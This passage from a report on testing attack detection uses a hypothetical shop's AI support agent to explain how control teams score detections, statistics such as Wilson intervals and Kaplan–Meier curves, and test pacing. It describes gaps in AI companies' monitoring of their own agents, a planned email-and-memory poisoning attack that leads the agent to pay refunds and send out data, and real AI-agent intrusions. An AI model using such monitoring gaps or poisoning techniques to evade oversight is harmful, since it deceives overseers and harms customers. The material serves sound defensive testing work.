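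*AI Integrity* (2026) comes closer to CISA's approach. It proposes that the US government fund regular exercises in which expert teams try to compromise AI systems at leading developers. These would be modelled on Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency red team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. One aim of the new exercises would be to find the minimum defences a blue team needs to detect and block an attack. A ladder of events addresses the same problem, but instead keeps the defences fixed and makes the attack louder. The proposal leaves open how a red team could test the poisoning of data before a model is trained.

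## Calculating what the defenders detected

In CISA's 2022 test, the organisation reacted to three of 13 loud events, or 23 per cent, but one of those reactions was only antivirus software removing a file. A control team has to decide what counts as a detection before it calculates a detection rate.

### Five meanings of "detected"

Suppose the testers at the kitchen-appliance shop carried out 40 actions. The control team can score each action on five outcomes:

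| Outcome | The clock stops when | Actions out of 40 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A log entry that identifies the action becomes searchable | 36 | 90% |
| Alerted | A system raises an alert that correctly concerns the action | 20 | 50% |
| Read | A person opens the alert or notices the action some other way | 8 | 20% |
| Understood | A person writes down that the action was unauthorised, and why | 5 | 13% |
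| Contained | The action can do no further harm | 4 | 10% |

Coverage here means the share of all test actions, including failed ones, that reached an outcome. Time to detect always runs from the test action to the outcome, so each outcome has its own time.

The shop could truthfully report a detection rate of 90 per cent or of 10 per cent. The full table is more useful than either figure because it shows where evidence goes unused. Staff read only eight of the 20 alerts, so another detector might only add to the unread ones.

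The outcomes don't always come in this order. In the test that CISA reported in 2024, the defenders partly contained the attack before they understood it. They took down the compromised website, though not its server, a week before they determined that an intruder had used it to enter the internal network. CISA's team also lost its access to a group of administrators' workstations, and nobody ever asked whether the activity there was part of the test. The control team should not credit the defenders with understanding an attack just because it stopped.

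MITRE's evaluations of security products made a similar distinction. According to Trend Micro's *The Storybook Approach to MITRE ATT&CK*, the evaluations separated telemetry, which shows only that a product processed data about an event, from a general detection, which marks the event as suspicious. Two higher grades required the product to identify the attacker's aim or method. These grades describe products, so they don't cover whether a person read the output.

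That omission matters a lot when people read few of the alerts. AI developers use automated monitors to check what their own agents do inside the company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts first, so the 50 are not a random sample. Even so, a monitor could flag nearly every test attack while hardly any reached a person.

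*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, criticises the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their monitors. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the time from attack to detection.

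The share of traffic that is monitored limits how many attacks the defenders can detect. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, set out to estimate how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity was monitored as of July. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that only about 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from the stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If a monitor caught 90 per cent of the attacks in the traffic it checked, and attacks were spread evenly over all traffic, it would catch about 68 to 85 per cent of all attacks.

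A detector can also look better than it is because it covers only some kinds of attack. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested detectors on 55 attacks that alter an AI agent's own stored state. One method could give a decision on only 23 of the attacks. It caught 19, which is 83 per cent of those 23 but 35 per cent of all 55. Another method caught all 55 but also flagged 58 of 60 samples of ordinary activity. The paper reports coverage, detections and false alarms side by side, and the shop should do the same.

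### How little a small test proves

A rate of three in 13 could come from an organisation that usually notices one such event in ten, or from one that usually notices nearly half. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small samples of yes-or-no results, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

limits = (p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

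Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of events, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 3/13 and n = 13, the limits are about 8 and 50 per cent.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.2 to 46 per cent. It does worse when the observed detection rate is near 0 or 100 per cent. If the organisation had missed all 13 events, the formula would give an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the organisation could never detect anything. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which concerns tests of language models, found that such intervals fail on small samples and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, did best on simulated yes-or-no data, and made Wilson the default in its software.

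Small tests are particularly weak evidence of improvement. If the organisation reacted to six of 13 events the next year, its rate would double to 46 per cent, with an interval from 23 to 71. That interval overlaps so much with the previous year's, 8 to 50, that the improvement could easily be luck.

When the defenders detect nothing, testers can still calculate an upper limit on the detection rate. If the true rate is q, the defenders miss n independent actions in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit of about 3/n. After 13 misses, the true rate could still be as high as 23 per cent by this approximation, or 21 per cent if calculated exactly. To show that defenders notice fewer than one action in 100, testers would need about 300 actions with no detections.

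The same rule applies to false alarms. If none of 50 ordinary refunds raises an alert, as many as 6 per cent of ordinary refunds might still raise one, which would mean three false alarms a day at a shop with 50 refunds a day.

All these calculations assume that the events are independent, but test events often aren't. CISA's 13 events included two pairs of nearly identical events (the new local administrator accounts and the moves between computers), and the organisation reacted to none of the four. If each pair was missed because of a single missing alert, the test had 11 independent events, and the detection rate was 27 per cent, with an interval from 10 to 57 per cent.

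Statisticians often estimate the loss with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

The n events fall into groups of m, and ρ measures how closely the outcomes within a group agree. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the defenders always catch either all of a group or none of it. Suppose the shop's 40 actions form eight groups of five, each group using one customer account, and ρ is 0.5. The 40 actions then carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Adding more refunds from the same eight accounts would help very little, since even a thousand from each account would together carry only about as much information as 16 independent refunds.

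CISA's 13 events are also not a random sample of what attackers do, so 3/13 does not estimate the chance that this organisation would catch its next intruder, even with a confidence interval.

### Actions that nobody has found yet

When a test ends, some actions usually remain undetected. If the testers plant an email on day 72 of an 84-day test and nobody finds it, the control team knows only that detection takes more than 12 days. Statisticians call this a censored observation. The same problem arises in medical studies when a patient is still alive at the end and the doctors know only how long she has survived.

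Suppose the testers obtain six similar wrongful refunds during a 12-week test:

| Refund | Day paid | Day of first correct alert | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 2 days |
| B | 10 | 15 | 5 days |
| C | 72 | None by day 84 | More than 12 days |
| D | 30 | 50 | 20 days |
| E | 50 | None by day 84 | More than 34 days |
| F | 24 | None by day 84 | More than 60 days |

The average delay for the three detected refunds is nine days, which makes the shop look fast because it leaves out the refunds that took longest. Counting the other three as detected on the last day raises the average to 22 days, which is still too low. Treating their delays as infinite overstates them, since the shop had only 12 days to find refund C.

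The Kaplan–Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each refund for as long as the control team was able to watch it:

1. For the first two days, all six refunds are undetected. On day 2 after payment, the shop finds one of the six, so the estimated chance of remaining undetected falls to 5/6, or 83 per cent.
2. On day 5, it finds one of the remaining five. The chance becomes 83 per cent times 4/5, or 67 per cent.
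3. After day 12, the control team can no longer watch refund C. The estimate stays at 67 per cent, but only three refunds remain under observation.
4. On day 20, the shop finds one of those three. The chance becomes 67 per cent times 2/3, or 44 per cent.
5. Observation of refunds E and F ends on days 34 and 60 without an alert, so the estimate stays at 44 per cent.

The median delay is 20 days, the point at which the estimate first falls below half. Among detected refunds alone, the median is five days. The area under the curve gives an average delay of 32 days, with each refund's delay capped at 60 days. The control team should not extend the curve past day 60, because it watched no refund for longer than that.

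The final figure of 44 per cent is still very uncertain because it is based on six refunds. By a standard formula, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 78 per cent.

In *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026) apply the Kaplan–Meier method to detectors such as CUSUM. They prove that when observation is cut short, this method underestimates the average delay less than dropping the undetected cases does. Some bias remains if the longest delays outlast the observation period.

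The method also estimates the time between false alarms. A quiet period that ends without an alarm is censored too, because the next false alarm would have come at some unknown later time.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the reason for ending observation is unrelated to how soon the defenders would have detected the action. The control team breaks this assumption if it removes a planted email because an analyst seems about to find it. A test that starts quietly and grows louder can also break it, because the early, quiet actions are observed for months and the late, loud ones for only a few days. A single curve would mix up loudness with observation time, so the control team should draw a separate curve for each level of loudness.

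### An experiment that changes only the pace

CUSUM formulas predict how quickly a detector would flag extra refund claims under ideal conditions. The control team can measure what the shop's own detector and staff catch by repeating one harmless action at several rates.

The action might be a £5 refund claim on an order that the control team placed itself. Each claim has its own order number in the sealed register, so the control team can recognise it with certainty. The money goes back to the shop. The testers use the same amount and script every time and space the claims evenly, changing only the number of claims a day.

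The testers' instructions must stay the same too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 attacks on five models, changing only the instructions and keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. The attackers were AI models trying to elicit harmful replies, so the size of the effect may not carry over to refund claims. But if the shop told its testers to "push harder" in the fast periods, it could no longer attribute the result to pace.

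The experiment could use two-week slots, each starting with four quiet days so that the effects of the previous slot can fade. A CUSUM score tuned to 20 extra claims a day falls by about 1.8 on an average quiet day, so a score just under the threshold of 5.9 needs three or four days to return to zero. For the remaining ten days, the testers submit 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 claims a day, and the slots with 0 are the control periods. Each round contains all five rates in random order, and five rounds take 50 weeks.

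The results might look like this:

| Test claims a day | Periods with a refund alert | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 5 | 4–62% |
| 2 | 0 of 5 | 0–43% |
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 4–62% |
| 10 | 3 of 5 | 23–88% |
| 20 | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |

Plotting the middle column against pace gives a rough detection curve. The shop's detector almost certainly responds to 20 claims a day. At five a day it raised no more alerts than when there was no test, so the single alert at that pace is no evidence of detection. Nearly a year of work shows only that the curve rises somewhere between five and 20 claims a day.

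The control team can draw a separate curve for each of the five outcomes. The recording curve should be flat, because a log ought to capture every claim at any pace. If it falls at 20 a day, the logging system may be discarding entries when it is busy. The reading curve could also fall at high rates if extra alerts overwhelm the analysts.

A test that varies the pace can't keep both the length of the periods and the number of claims constant. With periods of equal length, the fast ones contain 200 claims and the slow ones 20. If the testers submitted 20 claims at every pace instead, the slow periods would last longer and leave more time for chance alerts. Equal periods make the comparison with the control periods fair, and the control team can also report how many claims the testers completed before the first alert.

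Those control periods give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If the one false alarm came on the sixth day of its period and observation stopped there, the shop had one false alarm in 46 quiet days. Assuming a constant rate, the true average could be from one every eight days to one every five years. The shop can get a better estimate from its older records, if it has checked them for real fraud.

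The random order gives every pace some early periods and some late ones, which protects the comparison from gradual changes, such as the shop growing during the year or the analysts getting better at their work. But an analyst who discovers the test in the second round will look for £5 claims in the third. The control team should therefore report the periods before the first discovery separately, and change the customer accounts and products between periods.

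A model update can suddenly change the results. If a new version of the support agent refuses claims that the old version paid, the control team should count them as refused attempts, which may still be detectable in the agent's log, and leave them out of the figures for payments. If the monitor uses a language model, updating that model can also change the results. The shop can ask its provider to keep both versions fixed for a whole round. If that isn't possible, it should note the date of the change and compare only periods that used the same versions.

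### When two detection rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a similar problem with attack success rates, which researchers use to say that one jailbreak works better than another or that one model is safer. They argue that many such comparisons are between unlike quantities.

In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89 per cent of prompts and an older one on 31 per cent. But the new method counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 392 replies was harmful, while the older one had a single reply per prompt. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent ordinary harmful prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random, and 83 per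 cent of the prompts succeeded at least once.

Detection rates have the same fault when one company counts actions and another counts whole tests. Suppose the shop's staff notice 5 per cent of wrongful refunds. In a test with 50 independent wrongful refunds, they have a 92 per cent chance of noticing at least one. The shop could correctly report either that it detects 5 per cent of attacks or that it catches 92 per cent of red teams. A vendor could also raise the second figure by running longer tests, without changing its product.

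The judge that decides what counts as a success can distort a comparison as well. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect as:

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In a detection test, α is the true detection rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real detections that the scorer recognises. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of missed actions that the scorer counts as detected.

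Suppose two organisations each actually detect 20 per cent of test actions, and both count an action as detected if any alert occurs within ten minutes of it. At the first, 15 per cent of missed actions have an unrelated alert in that window, which raises the measured detection rate to 32 per cent. At the second, only 2 per cent of missed actions do, and the measured rate is 22 per cent. The first appears to have better defenders only because it has more unrelated alerts.

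Quiet control periods help correct this. The control team picks random moments when no test was under way, pretends that a test action happened at each, and applies the same matching rule. If 15 per cent of these imaginary actions appear to be detected, FPR is about 15 per cent. With a TPR of 1, the first shop's true rate is (0.32 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or 20 per cent. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of FPR, so matching on order numbers is still better.

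The test actions must also be ones that defenders should catch. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities in a published test and judged that only one clearly broke the provider's policy. The shop would make the same mistake if it marked an accountant down for ignoring a refund that its own returns policy allows.

Most of these faults are hard to fix afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse. If a control team stores only "three of 13 detected", later researchers will not be able to reanalyse its results either. If it keeps one row for every attempt, with the pace, the model version, the time of each of the five outcomes and the date observation ended, they can recalculate the detection rate using whatever definition the next test adopts.

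## How much realism a test needs

The experiment that varied only the pace of refund claims took 50 weeks, and most of that time went on keeping the claims slow and the analysts unaware. People who favour slow, covert tests accept such costs for the sake of realism. Their argument has three premises:

1. A test should predict how the defenders would perform against real attackers.
2. Defenders who know about a test behave differently.
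3. Serious attackers work slowly.

If all three are true, testers should work in secret and take their time. The first two are true only for some questions, and recent evidence has weakened the case for the third.

### Prediction and diagnosis

Prediction is only one reason to run a test. The ECB gives its tests no pass mark and wants them to show a firm its strengths and weaknesses. A very realistic test can do this badly. If the defenders don't respond for 12 weeks, the firm can't tell from that alone whether the logs lacked the evidence, the detector was badly tuned or the analysts ignored an alert. A less realistic test can still check one part of the system, just as pressing the button on a smoke alarm checks whether it can sound.

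One realistic test doesn't predict much either. If the shop misses the only attack in the test, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 0 to 79 per cent. The next attacker may also choose another route. The first premise is most persuasive when the shop wants to know how people behave without prompting, because pressing a test button can't show that.

### Where secrecy matters

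A warning makes people more attentive, but it doesn't add a missing field to a log or change a detector's threshold. Testers can therefore examine logs and automatic rules openly and keep secrecy for the steps that depend on a person noticing something.

An organization also learns more from an open test when its analysts fail than when they succeed. If they can't find the testers' actions even when they know the date and the target, unwarned analysts almost certainly wouldn't either. If they succeed, the organization has learned only the best performance it can hope for.

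An open test teaches the analysts what to look for, so a covert test soon afterwards would measure newly trained staff. An organization that already trusts its monitoring therefore has more to gain from starting with a covert test. One that has never checked whether its agent's logs reach its analysts should probably start with an open test, since a failure would make the covert test unnecessary for the time being.

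### How long real intruders stay

Incident responders publish dwell times, which measure how long intruders were present before anyone discovered them. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, covers its 2025 investigations in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigations of Brickstorm, a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies install on network equipment. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84 per cent of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

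| Intrusions | Source | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| All cases in 2025 | Mandiant | Median 14 days, up from 11 the year before |
| Espionage | Mandiant | Median 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers hired under false identities | Mandiant | Median 122 days |
| Brickstorm | Yoder and colleagues | Average 393 days |
| All cases | Sophos | Median 3 days |
| Customers whose systems Sophos monitors | Sophos | Median 2 days |
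| Organisations that called in Sophos's incident responders | Sophos | Median 5 days |

These figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so they probably understate how long the most patient intruders stay. They also depend on how quickly defenders detect intrusions. Sophos attributes its short median partly to faster attackers and partly to faster detection.

Dwell time often ends because the attacker chooses to reveal the intrusion. In 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and 44 per cent of those involving ransomware, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. In those cases dwell time measures how long the attacker needed, and the defenders might never have noticed the intrusion themselves.

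A long stay doesn't show that the intruder acted slowly, either. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, a Brickstorm intruder copied a central login server and deleted the copy 28 minutes later. Such intruders stayed hidden largely because they worked on equipment that security teams seldom monitored and used methods that left little or no telemetry. If the shop's testers imitated them by spreading refund claims over a year, they would copy the wrong feature, and testing the agent's unmonitored memory would come closer.

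Slow attackers are not always the most harmful. Some criminal groups break in and hand their access to others, who may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher describes attackers diverging in pace, with criminals working for immediate impact while spies and insiders try to stay as long as possible.

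### Attacks run by AI agents

Even spies may now work fast by using AI to automate their attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Sophos' *AI Security 2026*, published in July 2026, says that 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign was automated. It calls the case the closest to autonomous operation on the public record, but an anomaly rather than a trend.

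Later cases make it look less unusual. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Sygnia investigated a cloud attack that would normally take weeks, but which a lone attacker finished in 72 hours with the help of AI. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, September 2026) describes an extortion case that took less than ten hours. The attacker's agents mapped the company's network, searched its source code and took the master keys to its cloud AI systems. Cruz and colleagues estimate that human operators would have needed about two weeks.

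*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, November 2026) describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from that study, which covers more than ten campaigns between July and September. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity over two days. Another campaign involved more than 8,000 commands over 12 days.

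Other companies also report that attacks are getting faster. Microsoft found that AI lets attackers find passwords, move through a network and remove data in minutes instead of days, without any new methods of attack (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*). Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, found in its 2026 incident-response report that attacks which once took days now take hours. A CrowdStrike executive quoted in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) counted 26 attackers of this kind in 30 days.

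All these companies sell defences, and the size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. The two-week figure in the ten-hour case is an estimate, and some of the details came from the attacker during negotiations. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* that Unit 42 corrected its account a day after publication to make clear that the case was an intrusion, not a ransomware attack. Sophos found only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases up to October 2025, a deepfake video. This count is a minimum because AI use is hard to prove from telemetry, and it predates the cases of 2026.

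Faster attacks change what a test has to measure. Suppose an attack on the shop starts at 10 p.m. and sets off an alert at 11 p.m., which an analyst reads at 9 the next morning. She still has more than 13 days to stop an intruder who needs two weeks, but she is an hour too late to stop one who needs ten hours. Overnight delays matter because, in Sophos's cases, attackers released 88 per cent of ransomware outside business hours.

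AI also makes slow attacks cheaper, because a human who spends a year on one target has to be paid, while a program can wait at almost no cost. Yoder and colleagues found a copy of Brickstorm, which is ordinary software, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. An attack can also be slow by one measure and fast by another, as in the distillation campaigns that sent millions of requests through thousands of accounts.

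Slow pacing is therefore a poor default, but it is still worth testing. It is better to set the pace by the attacker's goal. An attacker who lives on small refunds gains by going unnoticed for months, while one who can copy the whole customer list in one night has little reason to wait. The shop should test both attacks, and use the fast one mainly to measure how quickly its staff respond.

### Fitting months of work into 12 weeks

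The European Union's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025), the regulation for financial firms described earlier, requires at least 12 weeks of active testing. The minimum is based on experience with earlier tests, and tests with a larger scope or more companies should take longer. Twelve weeks (84 days) is too short to reproduce even the median espionage case in real time. The average Brickstorm intrusion lasted more than four times the 12-week minimum.

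A deadline makes the attack less realistic. Testers may rush in the last weeks and take risks that a patient intruder would avoid. They can't wait for a chance event, such as a clerk leaving her password in a support ticket. They also know less at the start than a real attacker would. The ECB notes that real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, while a firm's internal network is especially hard to learn about lawfully.

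The firm can make up for this by giving the testers information in advance, which the ECB calls grey-boxing. This should be information that an advanced attacker could have found with more time and fewer ethical limits. For the support agent, it might include a list of its tools and the largest refund it can pay. In the ECB's experience, firms that share more relevant information gain more from the test.

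Once the attack has begun, a leg-up can replace a step that the testers couldn't complete in time. The plan sets a deadline for each step, and if the testers miss it, the control team supplies the access or information they lack. The ECB wants the control team to prepare this help early so that providing it doesn't cause delay or alarm. For example, a hastily created account could set off an alert.

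A leg-up saves time but also removes a chance of detection. Suppose the shop has a 30 per cent chance of catching someone who tries to steal a clerk's password, and a 20 per cent chance of catching someone who then misuses it. A real attacker would have a 44 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). If the control team hands over the password, the test measures only the 20 per cent chance. The report should therefore say that the result applies to an attacker who already has a clerk's password.

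AI may reduce the need for some leg-ups. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker using about 12 AI agents to develop and test malware, which cut weeks of work to days. An authorised red team can also use agents to prepare faster, if it keeps them inside the network barriers that automated testers need. But agents can't shorten the time testers spend waiting for an event in the target system. To learn whether a planted note survives until the support agent next summarises its memory, testers have to wait for the summary or ask the control team to trigger one.

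### Continuing after discovery

Sometimes the defenders find the testers early and the test can't continue in secret. As a last resort, the European Union allows limited purple teaming, in which the testers and the blue team work together for part of the active phase. The regulation lists three methods for doing this, and the time counts towards the 12 weeks.

In catch-and-release, the testers resume their attack after the defenders catch them. At the shop, an analyst who blocked a test customer would record how she found him, and the testers would continue with another account. War gaming tests decisions by senior staff, such as whether to switch off the support agent during a busy weekend. In a collaborative proof of concept, the two teams work together to check whether a particular defence works, such as a new rule meant to catch refunds to unknown bank accounts.

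Catch-and-release gives several detection times instead of one, but only the first can show how quickly unwarned staff detect an intruder. Later times show how quickly staff can find an intruder they are already looking for. This is useful because a real intruder may still have access after the first discovery.

### Replaying traces at a slower pace

Testers can't study a year-long attack by running it ten times as fast, because the extra claims would stand out ten times as much against each day's normal traffic. Replay avoids this problem. Unlike the two teams' joint review after a test, this kind of replay means inserting recorded test actions into a copy of old logs and running the detector on the result:

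1. The testers record what a refund claim leaves in the payment records.
2. An engineer copies the shop's old records and inserts such claims at the chosen pace, with matching dates and times.
3. She runs the detector with fixed settings and notes when it raises an alert.
4. She repeats this with other starting dates, and with no inserted claims to count false alarms.

Seven years of payment records contain 30 separate 12-week periods, so the shop could run the same test 30 times in a day or two. If the detector found the claims in 15 of them, the Wilson interval for its detection rate would run from 33 to 67 per cent. One live test would give a much wider range. Some old records may contain undiscovered fraud, and customers' habits may have changed since, so the most recent periods deserve the most attention.

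Replay can cover only as much time as the logs do. Kutscher warns that the common 90-day limit is far too short for investigating an intrusion like Brickstorm, and it is just as inadequate for replaying one. With 30 days of agent logs, the shop could replay several years of refund claims but only one month of conversations.

The engineer also can't assume that the support agent would have behaved the same way if the claims had come months apart, because its model, documents and memory would have changed in between.

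### Five designs compared

| Design | What it measures | What it cannot show | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly covert | Whether unwarned staff notice and stop a realistic attack | How close they came to noticing, if they stay silent | Very high: months of skilled work for one or two results | Test material stays in live systems for a long time |
| Staged, from quiet to loud | Which actions unwarned staff notice, and how loud these must be | How staff would react to a loud event without the earlier ones | Very high, with extra planning for each event | A loud event interrupts service to customers |
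| Catch-and-release | How fast staff find and remove an intruder again and again | Unwarned performance after the first catch | Moderate, but it takes up much of the analysts' time | Analysts take a real intruder for a tester |
| Open purple teaming | Whether the records contain the evidence and analysts can recognise it | Whether anyone would look without being asked | Low: a few days for a few actions | Staff write rules that fit only the testers' examples |
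| Replay | How a detector responds to many paces and starting dates | The behaviour of analysts, or of an agent or attacker that adapts | Lowest: an engineer and some computing time | Copies of customers' records leak |

Cost affects how often the shop can test. The ECB gives cost and effort as the reason firms normally wait three years between full tests. The shop could rerun a replay whenever it changed its detector, and hold an open session every few months.

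For a first serious test, a staged design is usually better than a wholly covert one. It begins with the same quiet attack, and if nobody responds, the later stages help explain why. The wholly covert design is better if the managers already know that their logs, detectors and alerts work and want to observe for as long as possible. Replay is best done before either, because it can show that the organization would learn almost nothing from a live test at some pace. Open work is best done afterwards, when it can no longer forewarn anyone.

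### A 12-week plan for the support agent

The shop might want to know if its staff would notice and stop wrongful refunds that an attacker gets through the support agent, whether the attack takes six weeks or one night.

Before the test, the control team obtains the providers' consent and checks that each channel produces its expected records. An engineer outside the blue team replays claims at one, two, five and 20 a day. The shop uses the CUSUM detector described earlier, tuned to detect 20 extra claims a day with about one false alarm a year. The detector would take an average of 231 days to detect one extra claim a day and 149 days to detect two, so the control team tests those paces only by replay.

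| Weeks | Channel and action | Pace | What the control team expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Chat: test customers claim £5 refunds on the control team's orders | Five a day, evenly spaced | A 60 per cent chance of an alert |
| 1–6 | Email and memory: a planted email leads the agent to save a false note, which a test customer uses to get £40 | Three actions, about two weeks apart | An accountant questions the refund within two working days |
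| 7 | None | No actions | The detector's score falls back to zero |
| 8 | Chat: more £5 claims from new accounts | 20 a day, evenly spaced | An alert after about three days |
| 9 | None | No actions | The control team saves the evidence so far |
| 10 | Chat and the agent's email tool: claims, then a list of 500 invented customers sent to an address the control team owns | One night from 11 p.m., with 20 claims in the first hour | Somebody holds the refunds within an hour of the alert and suspends the email tool within 15 minutes of the message |
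| 11–12 | All of these, with the blue team informed | As the two teams agree | Analysts find the actions they missed, or show which records are lacking |

The plan includes two leg-ups. If the agent hasn't saved the false note by the end of week 3, the control team writes it into the memory. If the agent refuses to send the list in week 10, the control team sends it through the agent's email tool. If the blue team discovers the test before week 11 and secrecy can't be restored, the testers switch to catch-and-release with new accounts, and the control team marks every later result as forewarned. A bank bound by the European Union's rules couldn't normally count the open work in weeks 11 and 12 towards its minimum, so it would need to do that work after meeting the minimum.

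A member of the control team must be reachable throughout, including the night in week 10. The testers stop if any of the following happens:

- A reply to a real customer contains text from the planted email.
- A real customer waits more than one extra working day for a refund because of the test.
- A staff member is about to call the police, the bank or another company about test activity.
- An alert points to possible intrusion and matches nothing in the operator log.
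- The agent sends anything to an outside address that is not on the agreed list.
- Test refunds in the first ten weeks reach £2,000. The planned total is £1,890, all of which goes back to the shop.

The control team writes down the meaning of each result before the first claim, while nobody has a reason to prefer one interpretation:

| Result | What it would mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
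| In weeks 1–6, an alert leads an analyst to the test claims | The shop can catch a fairly slow fraud, at least sometimes | Use replay to find the pace at which the detector fails |
| In weeks 1–6, an alert comes but nobody finds the claims | The alert may be chance, which has an 11 per cent probability in six weeks, or the analysts may lack the means to investigate it | Give them the alert again in week 11 and watch where they get stuck |
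| No alert in weeks 1–6, but one in week 8 | The detector works but is tuned to faster attacks | Retune it and check the new settings by replay |
| No alert even in week 8 | The detector is probably broken or lacks data | Repair it, then repeat week 8 before drawing any conclusion about the analysts |
| An accountant questions the £40 refund, but nobody finds the note | The accounts reveal the loss but not its cause | Record where each stored note came from |
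| The night alert arrives at once, but the first person reads it at 9 a.m. | The shop can detect a fast attack but can't stop it | Arrange night cover, or hold large batches of refunds automatically until morning |
| The agent refuses the claims or ignores the planted email | The model resisted these attempts, and the test has yet to measure the staff | Use the leg-ups and report the later steps separately |

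Silence from the detector in the first six weeks would be weak evidence of a fault, because a working detector has a 40 per cent chance of missing five claims a day for that long. Suppose the managers initially put the chance of a fault at 20 per cent. After six silent weeks, Bayes' rule raises that to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), or 38 per cent. A working detector has only about a 2 per cent chance of staying silent throughout week 8, so silence that week would raise the chance of a fault from 38 to about 97 per cent. The more conspicuous test in week 8 costs £700 in temporary refunds, but silence that week would give the managers far more reason to repair the detector than the previous six weeks of silence.
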